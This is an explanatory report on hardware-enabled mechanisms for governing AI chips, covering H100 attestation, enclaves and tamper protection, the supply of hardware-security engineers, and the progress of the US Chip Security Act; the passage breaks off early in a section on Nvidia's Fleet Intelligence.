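# Hardware and chip-security engineers for AI compute governance

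## What hardware governance is and which engineers it needs

Compute governance tries to steer the development of artificial intelligence through the chips and data centres it runs on. So far it consists mostly of paperwork, such as export licences, reporting thresholds and lists of forbidden buyers. Newer proposals would move part of this work into hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), which are features in or around an AI chip that report, prove or limit how or where the chip is used. For instance, a chip might show that it is still in the country it was sold to, or stop working when its licence runs out. HEMs require semiconductor and hardware-security engineers to design them, fit them into processors with tens of billions of transistors, and then try to break them. The think tanks, non-profits and government offices that want these features find such engineers hard to recruit, though people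 in the field disagree about how much of the slow progress this explains.

### Why governments look to the chips

Advanced AI systems need data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who holds the data or the algorithms can copy them and send them abroad at almost no cost. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips, by contrast, are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and that their supply depends on very few companies. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacturing, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies machines that the factories cannot do without. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them need not affect phones, cars or laptops.

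Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why compute is useful to regulators: large training runs draw so much power that they are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply hardware, and the number of arithmetic operations gives a rough measure of what a system might be able to do. These advantages are not permanent. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by the standards of the leading laboratories, but the technique would weaken any rule that depends on finding one big cluster. O'Gara and colleagues expect it to weaken rules about a chip's location or licence less.

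American export controls are the most developed use of this leverage. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the rules, has revised them repeatedly since. The controls are meant to keep the hardware behind the most capable AI systems away from rival militaries and surveillance services. They are weakest after a chip is sold. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while the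 investigation needed to blacklist it can take years. Exporters and officials had no reliable way at the time to learn who held a chip after export, so the controls restricted harmless and dangerous buyers alike.

Governments and researchers therefore want evidence from the chip itself about four things. The first is its location. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips. The second is its identity, because accurate data from the wrong chip is useless. The third is how much computation it has done. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, but regulators have no independent technical check on the figures and rely, Ansari notes, on what developers report. The fourth is whether anyone has tampered with the chip, because the owner of a tampered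 chip can make it report false data.

Some proposals would have the hardware enforce limits as well as provide evidence. Under offline licensing, a chip would need a new cryptographic licence after a set amount of work, and would slow down or stop without one. Other designs would cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed. The idea has a bad precedent in the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door for government agencies that the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. Privacy objections and security flaws kept it out of general use. CNAS points to better precedents in the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised software, and in Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

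### One chip, from power-on to signed report

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip from the Hopper generation, already contains many of the basic parts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how these parts work.

The sequence starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a secret number, the device identity key, into microscopic fuses on the silicon. Each chip has its own key, which nobody can change later and only one small security processor inside the chip can read. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed document confirming that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia product. The key and the circuits that guard it form the root of trust, on which the chip's other security checks depend. Anyone who extracts the key can load it into another device in another country and sign whatever they want. *CoVE* (2023), a design for confidential computing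 on processors that use the open RISC-V standard, leaves it to the silicon manufacturer to certify the root of trust, and it is hard to see who else could.

In secure boot, a chip checks each piece of its firmware before running it. Firmware is the low-level software, usually controlled by the manufacturer, that starts and runs the chip. When the power comes on, the first instructions come from memory that nobody can rewrite, and they load the firmware. Before each piece runs, an earlier stage checks that it carries a valid Nvidia signature. On the H100, a chain of small processors does these checks in sequence, and the sequence stops if a piece is forged or altered.

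A valid signature shows who issued the code, but not whether the code is any good. *Ontologising Trustworthy in the Telecommunications Domain* (2023) describes measured boot as a complement to secure boot. In measured boot, each stage computes and records a hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the code changes. The H100 also uses these measurements. It combines its fused secret with the fingerprints of its firmware to produce another key, the attestation key, so different firmware yields a different key. Graphcore, another AI chip maker, also made a key in its processor depend on the firmware, as *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes.

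An outside party can now ask for attestation, a device's cryptographically signed statement about its identity or the software it is running. The verifier's program collects five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root in case the computer hosting the chip has supplied a false one, and checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Then it fetches a report signed by the chip, which contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of one component. It compares these fingerprints with the reference list Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. If any fingerprint differs, the chip is not in its expected state.

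The attestation report identifies the chip and the firmware it runs. Verifying location would require an addition, such as signed replies to timed messages from servers in known places, and measuring the amount of computation would require a counter that the owner cannot reset. Attestation is already available commercially. Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring software for data-centre chips, uses it to confirm that chips are genuine and their configuration is unaltered, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which came after Hopper.

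The same machinery supports a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data out of reach of the machine's owner. With this mode on, the H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor and blocks the host computer from its protected memory. Gu and colleagues tested this barrier by trying to read all of the chip's control registers, which span roughly four million addresses. Turning the protection on reduced the share of addresses that returned a value from about 8% to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses. The researchers could not determine what all of those do because Nvidia does not publish the specification. Their system only allowed them to test one chip at a time. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe an enclave on Blackwell that spans up to eight chips and encrypts the links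 between them, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) relies on the same protection. Older statements that an enclave can cover only one processor are therefore out of date, though eight chips is still far fewer than the thousands needed to train a leading model.

Nvidia's engineers designed all this to resist software attacks and simpler physical ones, such as a probe on the wires between two chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents chips from a cloud company and wants the protection to work. But under an export control or a treaty, the chip's owner may want the protection to fail. O'Gara and colleagues treat the user as a possible attacker with physical access to the chip.

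Protection then has to be physical, and they define several grades of it. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply whether someone has attacked it. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by erasing its keys. Tamper-proof hardware would stop every relevant attacker, but it is unlikely to be available soon. Ansari argues that hardware governance should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspections do. This makes the engineering easier, but it assumes that inspectors can enter the building where the hardware is kept.

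### Who builds and tests each mechanism

According to Ansari, policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists have written nearly all of the literature on these mechanisms, while computer engineers who write about chip security rarely mention governance. A term like "on-chip metering" or "secure enclave" in a policy paper can therefore cover several different jobs without naming them.

| Purpose | What someone has to build | Who builds it | Who tests it |
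|---|---|---|---|
| Prove identity and firmware | Fused keys, boot code, signed reports | Chip architects, firmware engineers, applied cryptographers | Firmware analysts, specialists in key extraction |
| Prove location | Timed, signed replies from a key the owner cannot read | Firmware engineers, applied cryptographers, network engineers | Specialists in key extraction, network researchers |
| Count or limit computation | Protected counters, licence checks, shut-off circuits | Chip architects, logic designers, applied cryptographers | Formal verification engineers, physical attackers |
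| Prove facts about a training run in private | A secure enclave across many chips | Chip architects, firmware engineers, applied cryptographers | Firmware analysts, physical attackers |
| Reveal tampering | Enclosures, sensors, key erasure | Packaging and sensor engineers | Physical attackers |

A chip architect decides which blocks a processor has and what each block can access. The H100 already counts operations, memory traffic and power use, but Ansari observes that these counters exist for debugging and that firmware can access them. An architect who wants to turn one into a meter for regulators must decide who may read it and who may reset it, long before the chip goes on sale. A machine-learning engineer uses the same counters to make a program run faster and takes the chip's layout as given. A cybersecurity analyst also takes the layout as given, and normally arrives after the hardware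 is finished to look for weaknesses in how a company has set it up.

Logic designers turn the architect's plan into circuits. One published design for offline licensing, by James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which disables a piece of essential logic until the chip receives a valid licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, including the circuitry that checks the signature. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, less than half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100, so space is not a major obstacle.

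Getting the blocks through the design process intact is harder. Design software removes whatever looks redundant, including checks that never change the result in normal use. HEP, a project with German government funding that produced an open-source security chip, had to extend its design language to stop the tools from deleting such steps, according to RISC-V International's *Research consortium sets standards in the field of open source hardware*. The chip also needed people who could prove mathematically that its processor worked correctly, and others to build a circuit for fast cryptography. A machine-learning engineer can let a compiler rearrange code as long as the answer stays the same, but doing so here would create a security hole. A cybersecurity analyst who finds a flaw can usually ask for a patch, but a patch can't fix a flaw in the silicon.

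Firmware engineers are the closest of these people to ordinary programmers. They write the boot code, the signature checks and the replies to outside challenges, all of which must fit in a small space and run without an operating system. Machine-learning code runs many layers above the firmware. Nvidia designed its enclave so that existing AI programs run in it unchanged, and a machine-learning engineer could use it for years without working with the firmware. Security analysts in most companies do work with firmware, but they treat it as a product to update when the manufacturer issues a new version.

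The applied cryptographer decides what gets signed, with which key and in what order. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the computing licence, for example, needs the issuer's signature so that owners cannot forge it, a rising serial number so that they cannot reuse it, and a chip number so that they cannot share it. If any of these is missing, the scheme fails. Gaps in real products can be subtler. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the chip but left most of the accompanying labels readable and open to change, so an attacker might reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported this to Nvidia. Corporate security analysts choose and configure cryptographic products but seldom have to invent a protocol, and machine-learning engineers hardly ever do.

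Packaging and sensor engineers would build the tamper-evident enclosure, which involves problems of heat, materials and false alarms that neither machine learning nor network security prepares people for. Much of the existing research concerns smart cards and small controllers that use very little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and the heat has to leave the box without opening a path into it. The sensors must also be extremely reliable. If each chip's sensor misfired just once in ten years, 10,000 chips would produce nearly three false alarms a day, each of which might erase a key and interrupt a training run.

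Then someone has to attack the result, which is called red-teaming when the attack is authorised. On hardware, this means imaging a chip under an electron microscope, cutting and rejoining its wires with an ion beam, or working out a secret key from tiny changes in power use. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the tools are getting cheaper. Chip makers use similar methods to find out why a chip has failed, so some of the people with the right skills probably work in failure-analysis laboratories and have never thought of themselves as security researchers. Cybersecurity analysts usually face opponents who attack over a network and leave traces in its logs, which a physical attacker does not. Machine-learning engineers have some methods that help to extract a key from noisy power measurements, but someone still has to take the measurements.

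### Why the skill takes years

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, writes in *AI hardware* that the hardware expertise most in demand comes only after some years of studying or working with hardware. It does not think a policy researcher can pick up the necessary expertise on the side. Industry typically expects a degree in computer engineering, often a master's, before the practical learning starts.

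Much of the knowledge is also not in any book. Gu and colleagues, a team of eight at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct the H100's security system by intercepting traffic between its software and its internal processors and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. Nvidia staff said in a talk that the attestation report came from one internal processor, but in the patents it came from another. The researchers could not settle which was right, though an engineer on Nvidia's design team could look it up. These outsiders still found weaknesses in a commercial product, so outside testing is possible, but secrecy makes it slow and restricts it to people who already know what such a system ought to look like.

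Hardware skills also take a long time to learn because a chip designer may wait a year or more for the manufactured chip before seeing the effect of a mistake, while a programmer sees it within minutes. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip governance features. At that pace, an engineer would complete between two and six such projects in a decade. Outsiders can practise on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rewire after purchase, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest them as a starting point where AI chip makers will not cooperate. Working with FPGAs is good training in logic design but teaches much less about the heat, packaging or closed firmware of a finished AI accelerator.

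### Where such engineers would work

Chip makers are the only employers that can put a feature into a commercial AI chip. An engineer at Nvidia, AMD or Intel would design the root of trust, write and sign the firmware, and test both before release. CNAS calls these firms "uniquely positioned" for research on HEMs because they have the staff and the technology. AI companies mostly buy chips, and want above all to stop thieves from copying their models. A hardware engineer there would set security requirements for suppliers and check that enclaves are secure in the company's own data centres. Some AI companies, including OpenAI, have also begun to design chips.

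At a university, the same engineer would attack existing products, publish the results, build prototypes and train students. At a start-up, the engineer would develop one working product, perhaps location software or a sealed enclosure, that the company could sell to data-centre operators or license to a chip maker.

RAND, CNAS and similar think tanks need engineers to interview specialists, judge whether a proposal can work, and explain the answer to officials in a few pages. Little of this work involves handling chips, but it is difficult to do well without experience building them.

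CNAS recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) fund risky early research and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write security standards for AI hardware. BIS has a more immediate task. In October 2023 it asked companies to propose hardware features that would limit the training of dangerous models, and said that chips with such features might be exempt from some export controls. BIS will need someone who can tell whether the proposed features work as companies claim.

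## The view that the field has too few hardware engineers

To judge the features that companies propose, BIS needs someone who has built or broken similar ones. Perhaps the simplest explanation for the slow progress of hardware governance is that hardly anyone with this experience works on it. People who take this view can point to the very small number of people in the field and the many technical questions that only specialists can answer.

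### The headcount of 2023

Erich Grunewald, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to AI hardware careers, estimated in mid-2023 that about 10–20 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) were working on compute governance. He estimated that another 3–12 were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware.

He counted only people who aimed to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. That excludes a professor who studies tampering to protect bank cards, an Nvidia engineer who works on attestation, and probably most of the officials who enforce export controls. He also excluded support staff. But not all of the 10–20 people he counted were engineers. The most common job he describes is research, and if Ansari is right about who writes the literature, policy researchers and lawyers probably held many of the research jobs. Probably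 fewer than ten of the people he counted could design or attack a chip.

Grunewald explains in a footnote that he asked some people, added up those he knew of, and allowed for some uncertainty at the upper end. This works fairly well in a field where most people know each other, but it misses anyone unknown to both him and the people he asked. He was well placed to ask, since he worked on compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and wrote the guide as a contractor, according to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. He also had a professional interest in seeing the subject grow, and 80,000 Hours aims to steer people into careers it considers valuable.

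He drew cautious conclusions from the numbers. Researchers told him of "a strong need for AI hardware expertise today", but it was less clear whether the need would last five years, or whether the field needed many more experts or only a few. He thought the answer could change quickly and advised readers to look into it themselves.

He says that some aspects of AI hardware had no expert among people working on existential risk, and that a single knowledgeable person "could bring a lot of value". He does not name these aspects, but the backgrounds he recommends include chip architecture, hardware security, cryptography and semiconductor manufacturing, and any of them might have been missing. A missing specialty is a different problem from a general shortage. If a field has fifteen people who understand chip supply chains and none who can extract a key from a processor, five more supply-chain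 analysts will not fill that gap.

The figures are now more than three years old, and they predate both BIS's request for hardware proposals and the Chip Security Act. Grunewald expected that the field would eventually need fewer people to invent governance schemes and more to work out how to implement them, and a bill that requires location verification brings that closer. Nobody seems to have published a later count for compute governance alone. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the whole AI safety field has about 1,100 FTEs, 600 of them technical, up from about 400 in 2022. If compute governance had grown at the same rate, which is only a guess, Grunewald's 10–20 would have become at most 28–55. Even so, the IBM and Ohio State team that reconstructed the H100's security had eight members to study one product.

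### Which open questions need a specialist

Whether 20 or 50 people are too few depends on how much work there is. O'Gara and colleagues based their paper on an August 2024 workshop that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, held for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They list 24 open questions under four mechanisms: verifying facts about training, verifying how chips are connected, verifying location, and offline licensing.

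The authors do not sort the questions by discipline. By a rough count, eight clearly need a hardware-security specialist and two more are borderline. Many of the rest suit people in other fields. A network engineer could study how accurately reply times locate a chip near the border of a restricted country, and a machine-learning engineer could look for measurements that distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. The authors consider how to issue licences primarily a policy question.

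Licensing is a good example of the work these specialists would do. A licensed chip has to remember how much of its allowance it has used, even after it loses power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so the chip cannot record every operation there. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save when the power fails. The owner, who wants the count to stay low, might try to time a power cut so that the latest count isn't saved. Working out whether the design survives this takes someone who has attacked such circuits before.

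To enforce a cap on the number of connected chips, each chip would check the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and refuse to exchange data with any that lacked authorisation. An attacker has to tamper with every chip to defeat most of the other mechanisms, but might need to tamper with only a few to defeat this one. Those few could form a bridge between two supposedly separate clusters and pass averaged training updates across it, so that both clusters trained the same model. It is also unclear whether a regulator could adjust the cap remotely without creating a hole that a moderately funded attacker could use. Encrypted links between chips should help, and Nvidia's engineers have already dealt with part of this problem on Blackwell.

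All four mechanisms also depend on protection against physical tampering, which has a separate and longer research agenda. Someone has to retest today's counters, enclaves and protected memory with the chip's owner as the attacker. Nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on high-performance AI chips.

One idea on the agenda is an enclosure that supplies the cryptographic key to the data inside it. Each enclosure leaves the factory slightly different, and sensors can turn those differences into the key. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the sensors no longer produce the right key and the data stays locked. This protection works even when the power is off, so it needs no battery. Vincent Immler, one of the paper's authors, published a design of this kind with four colleagues in 2018. Adapting it to an AI chip would be a new problem because of the heat.

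Immler is one of the paper's ten authors, six of whom have faculty or research posts at universities. Most of the six, and probably all of them, come from hardware security, though this is an inference because the paper gives their posts but not their disciplines. Three work in electrical and computer engineering, and two others, Shivam Bhasin and Stjepan Picek, helped write an earlier paper on working out a neural network's structure from a chip's electromagnetic signals. The other four authors work at RAND, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. None of the ten lists a chip company as an employer.

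The paper supports the shortage view in one respect, because it describes a great deal of work that a policy researcher could not do. But the organisers found at least six specialists willing to attend a workshop and write about it, and the acknowledgements name at least eight more participants, including Patrick Schaumont, who has published on detecting tampering through changes in electrical impedance. The paper does not claim that any project has stalled for lack of engineers. The obstacle it mentions to testing protections on real AI chips is that the chip designers might not cooperate. The claim that a lack of engineers is holding the field back is therefore an inference from the amount of unfinished work.

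### What employers say they lack

If the field badly needed hardware engineers, its employers would probably say so. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations described the people they found hardest to hire. The answers were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, with no mention of hardware. In the write-up, 80,000 Hours tells readers that they often need neither ten years' experience nor a niche skill set, which is almost the opposite of what it tells people considering AI hardware.

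MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees were mainly short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. For governance jobs, they wanted people who knew from experience how government works. The interview report mentions neither chip design nor hardware security, though few of the interviews concerned governance. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes four kinds of people that employers want. One is an engineer, but this engineer knows about databases, machine-learning pipelines and large codebases. BlueDot runs introductory courses on AI risk and recommends them as the first step.

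The lack of reported shortages is weaker evidence than it looks. Grunewald's 10–20 people were 2.5% to 5% of a field of about 400. If compute governance had a similar share of the field's leaders, a survey of 38 would include only one or two of them, and their hiring difficulties would not be among the most common answers. A think tank may also have no failed search to report because it has never advertised a job for a chip engineer.

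Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Information security was among the main skills in 18.7% of all the postings and in 48.7% of those at AI companies, though most of the security staff these companies advertise for probably protect networks and models rather than chips. At non-governmental organisations the three most common skills were research, policy and outreach, and at public institutions they were policy, research and software engineering. So the organisations that write most of the proposals for hardware governance mostly advertise for skills other than hardware engineering.

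None of this shows how many employers wanted a hardware engineer, because the job board has no hardware tag. An advertisement for a chip designer could have been filed under research, software engineering, information security or the 4.8% of postings marked "other". Zurek also warns that organisations fill many jobs without advertising them on this board, or at all. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by 80,000 Hours, which runs the board, reports that employers often say they would love to hire people with many years or even decades of experience, but may not advertise such roles publicly. A count of postings could therefore miss demand for experienced chip architects.

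The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) discusses how to bring outside experts into government during a national security crisis involving AI. One of its eight groups of experts covers "engineering and hardware implementation". But a government that wants to call on such people in a crisis may not have a permanent job for them, and it might do better to keep a list of professors and retired engineers.

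### Chip engineers outside the field

Far more people have the relevant skills than Grunewald counted. Hardware security is an established academic subject with its own symposium and journals, several of which O'Gara and colleagues cite. More than 40 people wrote the works on chip attacks, tampering and secure hardware in that one reference list, which is twice the top of Grunewald's range for compute governance. The whole research community must be many times larger. Its members would need time to adapt from smart cards to AI chips, but far less than a policy researcher would need to learn hardware security from scratch.

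These engineers can also work for semiconductor companies. *Billions of Investment in Advanced Chips, but Who Will Build Them?*, an article on the technology recruitment and news site Built In, describes the roles those companies most want to fill. Hardware governance also needs two of them: register transfer level (RTL) design engineers, who write the description of a chip's logic that software turns into circuits, and security architects, who protect systems from the chip up to the cloud. The article says companies are looking for "unicorn" candidates who combine several specialties. A think tank that wants someone who knows both chip security and export controls is also looking for a rare combination of skills, and it pays less than those companies do.

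Claims of a shortage in the chip industry deserve some suspicion because the people who make them often gain from being believed. Chip companies and their trade associations can use a forecast shortage to ask for public training money and easier visas, both of which would give them more applicants to choose from. A recruitment site also has reasons to describe employers as desperate. The forecasts may still be right, but a total for the whole industry would be a poor guide to this problem because it would count factory technicians and process engineers along with chip designers, and very few of them could attack a root of trust. The numbers are also on very different scales. If hardware governance needs a few dozen engineers, they still exist despite a shortage of thousands elsewhere, though that shortage makes them more expensive and harder to recruit.

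AI might reduce the number of engineers the field needs. MATS Research's interviewees expected AI to take over much of the junior technical work within two to five years. They also said that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, which junior engineers tended to accept. They were talking about software, but if the same is true of chips, AI will greatly increase the output of the few experienced people in the field and do less for an organisation that has none, since nobody there could tell whether a plausible design was sound.

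### Few people or too few

The number of people who work in a field depends on how many qualified people want to work in it and how many jobs are funded. For example, compute governance would employ 15 hardware engineers if it had 15 funded jobs and 100 good candidates, or if it had 100 funded jobs and 15 good candidates. Training more engineers would mostly produce disappointed applicants in the first case, and more money would mostly produce vacancies in the second. Grunewald's headcount is consistent with either case, so we can't tell from it whether the field is short of candidates or jobs.

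Evidence that would tell the cases apart includes jobs that stayed open for a year, searches that ended without a hire, and projects that had money but no staff. Neither Grunewald nor O'Gara and colleagues report any. In 2023 Grunewald was unsure whether governments were far enough along in AI policy to want to hire hardware experts directly, which suggests that jobs were scarce at the time. He lists four Washington employers, all of them think tanks. A funding call is a better test than a headcount because the funder learns how many credible teams apply once there is money. Longview Philanthropy has run one for hardware.

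A field can also have money and applicants and still fail to hire. According to MATS Research, AI safety organisations have so little time to supervise new staff that they rely above all on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. An engineer who has spent ten years at a chip company is unlikely to have such a recommendation, and an organisation with no hardware expert can't easily judge the engineer's work itself. The first hire is therefore the hardest, which may be one reason some specialties had nobody in them.

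The gap matters more for building hardware than for assessing proposals. A think tank that wants to know whether a licensing scheme could work might need a specialist for only a few days, and Grunewald suggests that hardware experts can usefully advise governance researchers while keeping their jobs elsewhere. A professor who gives such advice five days a year adds almost nothing to a count of FTEs, so the count understates the field's ability to assess proposals. But part-time advice will not produce a tested enclosure or a new security block for a processor, and even the top of Grunewald's range looks very small for that kind of work.

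The best argument for recruiting engineers before the jobs exist is that training engineers and developing chips both take years. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers are producing more and more chips without governance features, so every delay adds to a stock that will be harder to govern later. If governments look for people to implement a law only after passing it, they will start several years late. An engineer who prepares for such work takes little risk, because hardware skills are valuable in industry whether or not the governance jobs appear. But for the same reason, many of the people encouraged to train may never work in the field. Grunewald recommends chip companies such as Nvidia as the best place to gain experience, but warns that people who go there may then find lower-paid policy or research work less appealing.

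## The view that the engineers are inside the chip companies

If experienced hardware engineers tend to stay at chip companies, one option is to try to get them working on hardware governance there. Grunewald's headcount did not include them, though much of their daily work is the kind that governance features require. People who hold this view think there are enough engineers, but that their employers lack a reason to assign them to governance work. A law, a government contract or the prospect of profit could provide that reason.

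### What only the manufacturer can do

Outsiders can do quite a lot with software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location verification, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100, some of them built by small teams outside the company. Outsiders have trouble when they need to change something below the software.

A university team could write better firmware for answering timed challenges, for example, but an H100 would not run it without Nvidia's signature. The team also cannot read the design files, which is why the IBM and Ohio State researchers had to reconstruct the H100's security system from the outside.

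The root of trust is even harder for outsiders to change, because Nvidia fixes its keys at the factory. A government that wanted its own key in each chip would have to persuade or force Nvidia to put it there, as it would for anything that needs new circuits, such as a counter that the owner cannot reset.

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, illustrates this dependence. As Nvidia describes it, customers install a small program with public source code on their machines, and the program sends the chip's signed attestation report to an Nvidia service. The service compares the report with Nvidia's own reference values and returns a pass or a fail. An outsider could rewrite the program, but every other step relies on Nvidia.

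### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main attempt to require these engineers' work by law is the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May. Its original text would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every export-controlled AI chip before it leaves the country. Licensed exporters would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with.

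In the bill's second stage, Commerce and the Defense Department would have a year to study additional features, including ways to check what a chip was computing and to change how a smuggled chip worked. Commerce would then have up to two years to require any it judged appropriate. The first stage called for techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law, which probably meant software. The second might have required new circuits, and therefore the engineers who design them.

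Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version of the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical help.

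By June the bill required much less of chip designers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the version Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill. Commerce would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. It would propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year, twice as long as the original bill allowed.

The new text also accepts several kinds of evidence that a chip is where it should be. Inspectors could visit the data centre and count the chips. A trusted American company that keeps control of its chips abroad could confirm that none are missing. The text calls this an attestation, although it is a company's assurance and involves no cryptography. Or the chip could exchange timed signals with a server in a known place. This last method is the hardest to evade, according to MIT Technology Review,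 as relayed by Infobae, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that it was also the cheapest.

Huizenga's version does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It applies to companies that design chips and exempts those that only manufacture them, so the duty would fall on Nvidia, not TSMC. But Nvidia could perhaps meet it by sending inspectors with a list of serial numbers, in which case the law might not put any hardware engineers to work on governance.

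The text does give companies a commercial reason to do more. Commerce's report would have to include any recommendations for looser export rules for chips that carry the security features. A manufacturer that built good security features might then be able to sell to more countries, which would probably motivate Nvidia more than the threat of a fine.

### Nineteen months in Congress

The bill's best chance of becoming law is inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) carried a report that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. All three were in the Senate text by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though the Trump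 administration had not endorsed them.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval on 3 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that Scott had agreed to put the three bills in the finished defence package and that they had changed very little. Eastland describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the final text keeps the choice of methods in Huizenga's version. If Congress passes the package by the end of the year and the June deadlines survive, Commerce's report will be due in the summer of 2027 and the final rule by the end of that year.

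The Act had therefore spent almost 19 months in Congress without requiring Nvidia to assign anyone. Committee schedules, negotiations and industry opposition caused the delay, and there is no record of lawmakers waiting for engineers. Meanwhile, Nvidia had built software that could do much of what the original bill would have required.

### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the House bill, is a former particle physicist who has designed several computer chips. Before the bill was introduced, he told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contained much of the technology for tracking chips, and independent experts it interviewed agreed.

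In November 2026 he went further in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, during technical discussions, that the company could implement the measures in the Act. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

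Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral evidence. It is also unclear what "this" meant. If the representatives had the later version of the bill in mind, they might have been agreeing only that Nvidia could count chips or roughly check their location, not that the check could withstand an owner who wanted to defeat it.

However, his account fits what Nvidia was doing. Before the company released its monitoring software, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated a location feature. The feature used the chips' confidential-computing functions and measured time delays, and customers would be able to install it as an optional update. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location verification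 "technically feasible to develop", though the group was campaigning for such a requirement at the time.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. This does not necessarily contradict what Nvidia's representatives reportedly said, because the association speaks for many companies, some of which may lack the keys and attestation services that Nvidia already had. But lawmakers heard the trade association's doubts in public, while one of them, who knew how chips work, heard something quite different in private.

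Foster said he had not asked the representatives why Nvidia did not adopt such tools voluntarily. Nvidia may have seen no need. Infobae reports that in October the company told MIT Technology Review that authorities and journalists had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already had. Managers who believe this have little reason to take engineers away from products that customers ask for.

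### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for some customers

Nvidia's actions on Fleet Intelligence are better evidence than what its representatives may have said, because the company announced each step publicly. The software seems to have started as GPU Health, which Nvidia offered to selected customers and described in almost the same words as Fleet Intelligence.

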